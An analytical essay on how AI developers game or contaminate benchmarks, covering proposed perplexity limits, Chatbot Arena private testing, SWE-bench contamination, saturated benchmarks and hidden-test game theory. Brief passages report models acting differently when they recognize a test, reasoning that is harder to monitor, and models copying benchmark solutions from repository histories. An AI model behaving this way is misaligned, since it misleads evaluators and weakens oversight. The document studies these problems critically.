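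Even gaming that affects every developer equally would weaken a limit, because a limit depends on developers' scores, not their ranking. If every developer could make its loss look 0.03 worse, a limit of 0.70 would in effect be 0.67. At OpenAI's recent pace, that difference is about ten weeks of progress.

Kaplan's remaining argument is closest to the Lucas critique. If developers couldn't improve pretraining any further, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller pretrained models. The past relation between loss and capability comes from a period when developers were free to reduce loss as far as they could, so it can't be used to predict what a limit on loss would achieve.

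This argument applies to an estimate in Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, which fitted the Epoch index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models to their perplexity and release date. At a given perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best such models overall. If the relation carried over, a limit would cut the pace of progress to 52 per cent of that overall rate at best.

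Ivanov doubts that this estimate would hold under a limit, and it could be wrong in either direction. If a developer doubled its spending on everything except pretraining, and the gains grew with the square root of spending, the 6.9 points would become 9.8, or 73 per cent of the old pace. But if reinforcement learning works well only on pretrained models that keep improving, the gains could shrink and the limit would slow progress by more than half. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers.

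Past data show that developers can make progress without lowering loss much. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's graph as evidence that nearly all its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. But the developers chose this when no limit existed, so the graph doesn't show how much faster they would progress if they had no alternative.

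Kaplan also thinks that the shift would make AI less safe, but his evidence is thinner. 机器之心 reports an automated audit of misaligned behaviour in four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. From the smallest pretrained model to the largest, they scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested. The audit also didn't test what he fears, which is a small pretrained model with much more reinforcement learning. However, OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models will improve too.

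How long developers expect the limit to last also matters, just as it mattered how long firms expected an investment tax credit to last. Pachocki's limits would end when developers reach a milestone. A developer that expects this soon has reason to keep improving its pretraining methods and store the results. Larsen and colleagues warn that such a stockpile would allow a sudden jump once the limit is relaxed or somebody breaks it. If developers expected the limit to be permanent, they would have much less reason to do this research and more reason to spend the money on reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because they expect a delay to be worthwhile and think developers could amend the standard as problems appear.

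Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. Several measures are harder to avoid than one, and evaluators with inside access would make gaming the measures riskier. But developers would react to these measures too, and the evidence that they track danger also comes from a period without limits.

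Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's statement doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In Lucas's terms, these details are part of the policy parameters λ, and without them nobody can work out how developers would respond.

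## What has happened to AI benchmarks after publication

Nobody has yet imposed a limit on perplexity, so the argument about it rests on predictions. But developers have been responding to public benchmarks for more than a decade, and researchers have measured some of the results and found all three forms of decay. The causes are harder to establish, because gaming and real improvement both raise scores.

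### ImageNet: lower scores in nearly the same order

For most of the 2010s, ImageNet was the leading benchmark for image recognition. A model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and its score is the share it gets right. Researchers tested their models on the same photographs for years, so they had many chances to pick methods that happened to suit those photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht and others, 2019) describes a check for this, which ran existing models on a new test built by following the original procedure for collecting and labelling photographs as closely as possible.

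The models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs. Because the drops were so similar, two models could swap ranks only if their old scores were within about 3 points of each other. The old scores therefore overstated accuracy on new photographs but were still a good guide to which model was best.

Reuse of the test doesn't seem to have caused the drop. If developers had been fitting their models to the old photographs, the highest-scoring models should have lost the most, but each gain on the old test came with a larger gain on the new one. Recht and his colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder.

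### Why rankings of language models are less steady

*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarizes an argument from Moritz Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). Rankings were surprisingly stable across datasets in the ImageNet era, but they are much less stable on benchmarks that combine many tasks for language models. Adding weak models to such a benchmark can change the order of the top models, and models pretrained on huge amounts of text may have memorized the test.

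Adding weak models to a benchmark can reorder the stronger ones if tasks are combined by mean win rate, which is based on how many rivals a model beats on each task. Suppose A beats B on one task and B beats A on two others, so B leads. Now add two weak models that score between A and B on the first task but lose to both on the rest. A beats three rivals on the first task and two on each of the others, seven in total. B beats none on the first and three on each of the others, six in total. A now leads, although neither A nor B has changed.

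Memorization was less of a danger with ImageNet, because developers trained their models on a separate set of labelled photographs. Language models learn from text and code collected across the internet, which may include the test and its answers. In 2024 Riddell, Ni and Cohan compared models' results on programming problems that were very similar to their pretraining data with results on problems that were not. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives the gap as between 32 and 62.5 per cent. Memorization may not explain all of it, since the problems that appear most often online may also be the most routine.

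Small details of the test procedure also affect scores. Evaluators often show a model a few solved examples before each question, and Su and colleagues changed only the character that separates them, such as a comma or a hash sign. They tried 30 characters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The scores of three small models varied by 18 to 29 points, and any of the three could rank first, depending on the character. The score of OpenAI's GPT-4o ranged from 33 to 79 per cent. A developer who runs the test on its own model can therefore gain points by choosing the format, although this variation is not a reaction to publication.

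### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, has no fixed questions. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over a rival should win about 64 per cent of their contests. Since the questions keep changing, the Arena ought to be harder to game than a fixed benchmark.

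*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined two million Chatbot Arena contests between 243 models and found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025, and academic laboratories had none. In the toy model of gaming, only differences in gaming ability distort a ranking, and unequal access to private tests is such a difference.

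Choosing the best of several versions raises a score in two ways. Suppose ten identical versions each have a true score of 1,200, and chance moves each measured score by about 10 points. The highest measured score will average about 1,215. The extra 15 points are luck and disappear if visitors keep voting on the published version. But if the versions really differ, the company has also found one that visitors like more, and that part of the gain lasts.

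The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, and their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, enough for a model to win 51.6 per cent of contests against an otherwise equal one, and expected the gain to shrink as more votes came in.

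Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the real site. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, a difference within the margin of error, yet four other models ranked between them. Two different candidates for another release scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them and margins of error that barely overlapped. LMArena regards choosing the top-scoring version as useful because it helps companies find their best model. This is true if visitors' votes reflect what customers need and the company releases the version that won, but Singh and colleagues found that the Arena did not guarantee that release.

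Neighbouring models on the Arena leaderboard have such close scores that a few votes can change their order. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, searched a set of 57,477 Arena votes for those that most affected the ranking. Reversing three of them, or deleting five, changed which model came first. Randomly chosen changes had almost no effect, so ordinary voting errors are less of a threat than a deliberate attack. A buyer also loses little by choosing the wrong one of two nearly tied models.

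### Training on Arena data

Each contest also gives a company a visitor's request to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2 per cent of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received 29.7 per cent between them. LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9 per cent of the total, not the 8.8 per cent it said the paper had claimed. The two sides' figures are closer than this suggests, because Singh and colleagues counted open-weight models separately from fully open-source ones, which received 8.9 per cent. Together, the two groups received 38.6 per cent.

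Old Arena requests are useful for training because some of them recur. Of the requests that Singh and colleagues received in December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January. To estimate how much such data help, they trained three copies of a small model for the same number of steps, with different shares of Arena data. Another AI model then judged each copy against a Llama model of similar size on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the Arena.

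| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU fell slightly. Singh and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, in which the model learned the peculiarities of the Arena instead of becoming better in general. The result is also compatible with a real improvement, because MMLU tests exam knowledge, and a model that has learned to answer visitors' requests may serve similar customers better without knowing any more history or law. Neither test measures deployment value, so the experiment shows that training for the Arena raises the win rate, but not whether the increase reflects gaming or real improvement.

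LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions without human voters, so a gain there is not a gain on the Arena. Singh and colleagues had relied on a 98.6 per cent correlation between the two. The Lucas critique supports LMArena's objection, because that correlation comes from existing models and need not hold for one trained to do well on such requests. However, Singh and colleagues did not try to find the best training mixture or settings, and a company with more data and a reason to win could probably achieve a larger gain.

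Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since most of Singh's team worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and LMArena was defending its own product. In response to the criticism, LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until that model had collected 2,000 new votes.

### How many tasks a developer would have to train on

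The Arena experiment measured how much one developer could gain from a given amount of training. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, instead calculated, for each model, the smallest number of benchmark tasks its developer would have to train on to put it in first place. They used published scores for 22 models on MMLU and for 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. They assumed that after this training the model would get a perfect score on the tasks it was trained on, and that nothing else would change.

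The answer depends on how the benchmark combines its tasks. The table gives the number for the median model.

| How the benchmark ranks models | Subjects needed on MMLU (of 57) | Tasks needed on BIG-Bench Hard (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority (at least level with each rival on half the tasks) | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

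A developer can easily raise an average by concentrating on its model's worst subjects. A model that trails the leader by 3 points on MMLU's average needs 3 × 57 = 171 more points across the 57 subjects to catch up. If it scores 60 in each of its five weakest subjects, raising those scores to 100 adds 200 points. Under the mean win rate, improving in a subject helps only if the model overtakes others there, so a strong model, which already beats most others, gains little from each subject.

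The median model is far from first place, so the figures for models near the top matter more. Two of the 22 models could overtake the leader by training on five MMLU subjects or fewer if models are ranked by average score, but none could if they are ranked by mean win rate. Counting the leader itself, which needs no training, the figures are 14 per cent and 5 per cent of the models.

Gordienko and colleagues say their assumptions deliberately favour the developer, since training on leaked questions may raise scores only partly and may lower them elsewhere. The real numbers needed for gaming are therefore probably higher. The calculation does not show how many developers game benchmarks.

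Mean win rate is the hardest rule to game, but adding other models can change the order of two models, as happened to A and B when weak models joined. HELM, a widely used collection of tests for language models, began with mean win rate and switched to average scores for a 2025 version, partly for this reason. Average scores make the ranking independent of which other models are present, but they are easier to game.

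### Benchmarks that run out of difficulty

A benchmark can also become saturated when models solve nearly all of its problems. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of the set, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 per cent on a revised version that September and had solved the last problem no AI had yet solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

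ARC-AGI-3 lasted an even shorter time. It consists of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player must discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard test setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

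These figures show that the benchmark has lost some of its ability to distinguish between models, because the next model can beat 97.6 per cent by at most 2.4 points, however much better it is. Real ability and memorized answers could both produce such a steep rise, so the figures don't show what caused it.

To tell whether models have improved or have only learned the benchmark, evaluators need evidence from outside it. They can write new problems of the same difficulty and see whether the score holds up, as Recht and his colleagues did for image classification. They can also give the model problems that nobody has solved, since there are no answers to memorize. If a high score holds up under such checks, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between top models because they have improved. Its past scores remain a valid record of progress, and people can still use it to check for a minimum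 standard. If the score collapses, the benchmark has been misleading for an unknown period.

GPT-6.2 Astra gained almost 30 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a change in the software around it, which makes its two scores harder to interpret. The standard setup understates what customers will get if they also use the model with such software, but the score of 100 overstates it if the adaptation helps only with these puzzles. The choice of setup also affects the ranking. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, ahead of Astra's standard score but behind its score with the added software.

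### SWE-bench Verified, from release to withdrawal

SWE-bench Verified has an unusually complete history, partly because its publisher, OpenAI, later audited it. The original SWE-bench dates from 2023. Each task is a real bug report or request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report or request along with the project's code, and must change the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see.

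Many SWE-bench tasks were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers checked 1,699 of them, with three developers reviewing each task. OpenAI dropped any task in which at least one of the three saw a serious flaw, which removed 68.3 per cent. In August 2024 it released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2 per cent of these, compared with 16 per cent on the original benchmark. OpenAI warned at the time that models pretrained on internet text had probably already seen the tasks, because they came from public websites.

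SWE-bench Verified became a standard figure in product launches. Ganhotra writes that OpenAI and Anthropic published the score alongside their other headline results, and cites a survey of 100 heads of corporate IT in which outside benchmark scores were a routine part of choosing a model. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, called the benchmark one of the best public tests of its kind but limited by its focus on simple bug fixes in familiar projects.

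Progress then slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the tasks. Most of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions. One required a function name that the task never mentioned, and another checked whether three bugs were fixed when the task described only one.

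That amounts to about 82 flawed tasks out of 500. A model that failed all of these and solved every other task would score 83.6 per cent, less than 3 points above the best score at the time. The best score was therefore already close to the benchmark's effective maximum. The true maximum may have been lower, or higher if good models can guess some of the missing requirements. Because the audit covered only tasks that o3 found hard, it was also unlikely to catch tests so lax that they accept wrong solutions.

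OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks, and all three reproduced parts of the official solutions or task descriptions. Google's model did this for one task when given only the task's ID number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included a setting that was described in later release notes but not in the task.

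Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. OpenAI did not estimate how much exposure had raised each model's score, so this comparison doesn't show that memory produced the whole gain. If exposure had helped all the leading models equally, their ranking would be unaffected. OpenAI's probe confirms that leakage occurred in models from three companies, but it can't show which models benefited most.

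Finding a benchmark's answers in a model's training data doesn't show that the developer gamed the benchmark. A developer that trains on all the public code it can find will pick up published answers without intending to. The harm comes from publication itself. The theory of gamed scores doesn't cover this cause, and lowering the stakes would not remove it.

### The replacement

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer, more realistic tasks. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, and in July 2026 the company retracted its recommendation.

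Reviewers judged 249 of the tasks to be broken, but the best model failed only about 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. For about 69 of the 249, the reviewers' main complaint was that the tests checked too little, which makes a task easier to pass. The model must therefore have passed at least 36 tasks whose tests were too strict or whose instructions were incomplete or misleading. It may have guessed well or already known the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that another evaluator, Artificial Analysis, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories.

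A benchmark can stay in use after it is withdrawn. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score on SWE-Bench Pro with a note that laboratories had seen evidence of memorization. Anthropic added a similar note to its results for Claude Opus 4.7. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks for either benchmark. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate the scores using only the sound tasks, which would be the simplest way to check whether the ranking was right.

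Epoch AI still runs SWE-bench Verified but labels it "Flawed". According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, scores rose significantly in February 2026 after the group upgraded the software around the models and their working limits. The group deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human solution. This prevents the copying that Artificial Analysis found, but it can't remove what a model learned in training.

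### Equal scores and unequal work

Few studies compare benchmark scores with deployment value, because someone has to grade real work by hand. Epoch AI made this comparison in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), using tasks from its own research. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly tied on its benchmark index, but on these tasks Astra averaged 65 per cent of the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, and Fable averaged 82 per cent.

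A buyer with similar work who relied on the tie and chose at random would lose 8.5 points on average, compared with one who knew about the difference. None of the six models that Epoch AI tested met its standard on any task, which a buyer also could not have predicted from high benchmark scores.

Gaming might explain part of the 17-point gap, but a simpler possibility is that most benchmarks miss some of the models' weaknesses. Epoch AI found that the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and have trouble picking out the most important findings. These weaknesses matter little on questions with a checkable answer, which make up most benchmarks. Two models can therefore get equal benchmark scores without gaming and still differ in how well they do open-ended work.

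The comparison covers only one employer's tasks, and other employers might see a smaller gap or the reverse order. Both models are also at the top of the index, where scores differ little. The index could still be a good guide to the difference between this year's best models and those of two years ago. But companies choosing a model mostly compare the current leaders, and they can learn little from a near-tie on the index about which one will do their work better.

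## Renewing or hiding the test: the repeated game between evaluator and developer

An evaluator whose benchmark is no longer a good measure can replace its tasks, as OpenAI did when it moved from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro, or keep the tasks hidden. How well either remedy works depends on what developers and evaluators learn from each round of testing.

### Why a published test rewards only what it contains

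Evaluators don't have tests for everything that matters. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted the questions in existing benchmarks by the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. It found 31 questions on offensive hacking and none on evading human oversight, self-replicating or doing AI research.

Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, built a model around such blind spots. Let F be the set of all tasks that matter, each weighted by how often people need it. Deployment value is a model's weighted average performance over F. The evaluator knows about some of these tasks. The developer knows about some too, possibly including ones the evaluator has never thought of. The game has three moves:

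1. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and turn the results into a score.
2. The developer sees the announcement and builds a model.
3. The evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score.

The developer wants a high score, while the evaluator wants the model to be valuable in deployment. Training for a task makes the model better at it, so nobody is gaming the test, but harm comes from what the developer neglects.

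Suppose customers need programming and customer support equally, and a developer has 100 units of training effort to divide between them. A skill that gets x units reaches a performance of 10√x. The evaluator has only programming tasks. The table shows how the developer divides its effort, depending on how likely it thinks a programming task is.

| Chance the developer gives to a programming task | Programming | Support | Deployment value |
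|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 75% | 95 | 32 | 63.2 |
| 58% | 81 | 58 | 69.7 |
| 50% | 71 | 71 | 70.7 |

If the evaluator publishes its tasks, the developer is in the top row. Neglecting support doesn't lower its score, so it puts all its effort into programming. Its model scores 100 but is worth 50. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can avoid this in general, because for any such set there are omitted needs that make the developer's best choice bad for society. The proof constructs those needs, so it doesn't show that the loss is large in practice. If programming practice also made models better at support, publishing the tasks would do less damage.

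Now suppose that the evaluator hides its tasks and draws one at random. The developer has to guess which kinds of tasks the evaluator has. If it thinks support tasks are as likely as programming tasks, it splits its effort evenly and reaches the best possible deployment value, even though the evaluator has no support tasks. Hiding the tasks works here because the developer overestimates the range of tasks the evaluator has.

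In general, the loss of deployment value is at most 4B times the distance between the developer's beliefs and people's actual needs. B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task. The distance is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two probabilities assigned to any group of tasks. In the 75 per cent row, this distance is 0.25.

This paper may not have been accepted, so it is safer to treat it as a submission. Its footer names NeurIPS 2026, but the file still contains the checklist instructions that authors have to delete before submitting, and its code link is the anonymous kind that authors use during review.

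### What developers learn from each round

A hidden test doesn't stay hidden if the evaluator uses it repeatedly. In the repeated version of the game, the evaluator draws k tasks in each round and reveals them along with the score. The developer starts with beliefs that match people's needs, and Truong and colleagues give these beliefs the same weight as |F| observations, one for each task in F. After t rounds it has seen kt tasks, so the share of its beliefs that comes from the evaluator's own selection is

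kt/(kt + |F|).

The loss is at most 4B times this share, which starts at 0 and approaches 1.

Truong and colleagues then let the evaluator correct its blind spots. In each round it finds a gap, for instance through user complaints, and shifts a fraction ρ of the test's weight towards tasks in that gap. What the developer learned earlier goes out of date at the same rate. New observations arrive at k per round while a fraction ρ of the old ones expires, so the developer never has more than k/ρ useful observations. Putting k/ρ in place of kt gives a long-run share of

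k/(ρ|F| + k).

With 400 possible tasks and 8 revealed per round, the shares are:

| Rounds | No correction (ρ = 0) | Correction at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Long run | 1.00 | 0.17 |

If the evaluator corrects a tenth of the test each round, the developer's knowledge stays at the level it would otherwise reach after ten rounds.

In the example with programming and support, a developer that starts with even beliefs and sees only programming tasks gives programming a 75 per cent chance after 50 rounds without correction. Deployment value falls from 70.7 to 63.2. At a share of 0.17, the developer gives programming a 58 per cent chance and deployment value is 69.7.

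These results are upper limits on the loss, and the constant 4B makes them loose. No loss can exceed B, so the limit is uninformative once the share passes a quarter, which happens in round 17 without correction. With correction, the limit stays at about two thirds of B. The actual loss may also be small even if the developer learns everything, because knowing the evaluator's tasks does no harm when those tasks match people's needs.

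The optimistic result also depends heavily on the developer's starting beliefs. The share of 0.17 is small because the developer keeps returning to those beliefs, which Truong and colleagues assume match people's needs. If the developer had always expected a programming test, erasing what it had learned would not help. They also prove another limit, which falls as the evaluator's own mix of tasks gets closer to what people need. But in the setting they plotted, that limit levels off at about 0.4, so it does not improve on the 0.17 for 8 tasks per round.

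### The MMLU-Pro simulation

Truong and colleagues tested the theory on data from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They used the answers of 48 AI models to 13,542 questions to estimate how much each question draws on each of eight underlying skills. Then they simulated an evaluator and a developer, who had a fixed budget to divide among the eight skills. Of the 400 tasks in the pool, the evaluator knew only the 90 that needed none of four "hidden" skills.

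When the evaluator published its tasks, deployment value stayed well below the optimum however many it published, because every task pointed to the same four skills. When it drew tasks at random and kept them hidden, a developer came close to the optimum if it knew about all eight skills and had enough practice tasks of its own. A developer with broad awareness of the skills but few practice tasks, or with many tasks on few skills, did much worse.

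They then ran the game for 200 rounds with different values of k and ρ. Without correction, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. With correction, it rose at first and then shrank. The total loss was highest when the evaluator revealed many tasks per round and rarely corrected its selection, reaching more than 80 times its level in the best part of the range. Truong and colleagues point out that many benchmarks work this way by default, because their evaluators publish everything and seldom update.

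The experiment uses real data on which skills each question needs, but it simulates the developer's behaviour. This developer does what the theory assumes, so the experiment shows that the formulas describe their own model reasonably well. It is not evidence that OpenAI or Google would train more broadly if the tests were secret.

### What repeated submissions reveal

Scores can leak information about a hidden test even if the evaluator never reveals any of its tasks. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt studied this in machine learning competitions, such as those on Kaggle, where competitors see the test cases but not the answers and can submit as often as the rules allow.

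Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions. A competitor who knows none of the answers submits 1,000 lists of random answers. Each list gets about half right, give or take 0.8 of a percentage point. The competitor keeps the 500 or so lists that scored above 50 per cent and answers each question by a majority vote among them. Each of these lists is slightly better than chance on these questions, and the vote combines their small advantages. The combined list scores about 61 per cent on this test, but it would still score about 50 per cent on any other questions.

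Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a simple defence in *The Ladder*. The leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one point and a best score of 70, a submission that gets 70.6 still shows as 70, and one that gets 71.4 shows as 71. The published score can rise at most 100 times, however often someone submits, so the competitor learns very little. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error that repeated submissions can cause grows with the square root of the number of submissions. With the Ladder, the worst-case error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number. Going from a thousand submissions to a million could raise the error on an ordinary leaderboard about 32-fold, unless it reaches its maximum first, but raises the Ladder's worst-case error by at most a quarter.

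Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a test of this size. The ordinary leaderboard soon showed scores far better than chance, while the Ladder's scores stayed close to the truth. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition. The Ladder's ranking differed from Kaggle's in only a few places, and the differences were not statistically significant, so the defence makes little difference to the ranking when nobody attacks.

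The Ladder could also explain why reusing the ImageNet photographs for years did so little harm. If researchers care only about whether a new model clearly beats the best one so far, they ignore small differences in scores and behave as if the Ladder were in place.

Its protection requires many test cases. The guaranteed error shrinks with the cube root of the number of test cases, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a thousand times as many. A randomized version in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) reduces this to about 320 times as many. If one competitor has several accounts, the number of test cases needed for the same guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015). A company that privately tests many versions of a model, as some did on Chatbot Arena, is similar to a competitor with several accounts.

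The Ladder protects the answers to particular questions, but it can't stop a developer from working out what kind of questions the test contains and neglecting everything else. That is the problem in Truong and colleagues' game.

### Tests built from the models' mistakes

Some evaluators renew a benchmark by asking people to find cases that current models get wrong and adding those to the data. Developers train on the expanded data, and the process repeats. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner treat these dynamic benchmarks as an attempt to make good use of performativity, because the data are meant to change in response to the models.

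In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) asked how long adding models' mistakes to a benchmark keeps producing better models. They assumed that developers can always fit a model to the current data with error at most ε, and that people find all of its mistakes. Each new dataset mixes, in equal parts, the original data and the mistakes of each earlier model.

Let ε be 5 per cent. The first model gets at most 5 per cent of cases wrong. Its mistakes make up half of the next dataset, and the second model can be wrong on at most 5 per cent of that dataset, so it repeats at most a tenth of the first model's mistakes. Both models are therefore wrong on at most 0.5 per cent of cases. With a third model added, a majority vote among the three is wrong on at most 1.5 per cent of cases. In general, three rounds reduce the error from the order of ε to the order of ε².

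More rounds may not reduce the error. After 19 rounds, the dataset has 20 equal parts, and each earlier model's mistakes make up one of them. A new model with an error of 5 per cent can then get one whole part wrong, repeating mistakes that an earlier model had corrected. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds and any way of mixing the data, there are cases where the error stays above ε²/8, which is about 0.03 per cent when ε is 5 per cent.

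Wrong labels make the problem worse. Suppose people disagree about 10 per cent of cases, so that the labels on those cases are effectively random. A model that is right about everything else will be marked wrong on half of the disputed cases, and these will be its only apparent mistakes. If those mistakes make up half of the next dataset and the other half is drawn as before, the share of the benchmark with no agreed answer rises from 10 to 55 per cent.

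Shirali and colleagues also simulated the process on two standard datasets, one of photographs and one of sentence pairs. The error stopped falling after a few rounds and never reached zero, although a perfect model existed. A more complex design runs the three-round process three times and combines the results. It reduces the error to the order of ε³ but takes nine rounds of data collection.

An evaluator who wants to measure deployment value should draw a different lesson from this than one who wants to improve models. Adding whatever current models get wrong keeps a test difficult but gradually makes it less like ordinary work. Truong and colleagues' correction starts with what people need that the test lacks, whether or not current models find it hard.

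### Can an evaluator announce the rules and hide the questions?

Lucas wanted authorities to announce their rules, because people then respond in a settled way that others can learn to predict. An evaluator can do this and still keep its test secret. In Truong and colleagues' game, the evaluator announces its rule and hides only which tasks it will draw, much as a tax office can publish how it selects returns for audit without naming the taxpayers.

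*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, recommends that evaluators hide a benchmark's questions and answers but publish its design, meaning what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. The paper cites the SAT, the American college admissions test, which keeps its live questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

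Hidden questions clearly help against memorization. The same paper cites a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. It is less clear whether hidden questions combined with a published design still reward breadth, because the design shows developers what the evaluator doesn't test. If the published list of skills includes programming but not support, the developer is back in the situation in the top row of the table, even though it has never seen a question.

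The evaluator could keep the list vague so that the developer goes on training for support just in case, but this would work only until the tasks revealed in each round showed that support never comes up. The temporary gain resembles the extra output from surprise inflation in Lucas's model of the Phillips curve, which disappears once people's expectations catch up.

So an announced procedure with hidden questions can satisfy both Lucas and Truong et al., but only if the announcement is broad and true. Suppose an evaluator lists eight skills that people need and tests two of them, chosen at random, in each round. Each test omits most of the list, but developers still have reason to train for all eight, and they have nothing to unlearn because their beliefs are correct. The evaluator can also announce how it will find and add needs that nobody has listed yet. That is also a rule in Lucas's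 sense, and it gives developers reason to expect tasks that neither side can name today.

Announcing exactly what a test will count can also work when people want those specific things. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Design* describes how scores on an index of AI companies' transparency jumped after its first release, and attributes the jump to companies learning which indicators the index used and adjusting what they disclosed. This made the index a distorted measure of general openness, but people who wanted those particular disclosures got them.

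#### Hidden questions that developers can still anticipate

Hiding the test questions may not stop developers from training for the test. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that some evaluation platforms are also used for reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore train on thousands of tasks that closely resemble the hidden ones without seeing the test itself. The model's score would be accurate for that kind of task but could still overstate how well it does messier work.

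A hidden test can also measure something slightly different from what its public description suggests. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, funders and 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. Language models made the decisions for the developers, funders and regulator. Moving from public to hidden tests narrowed the gap between score and customer satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three.

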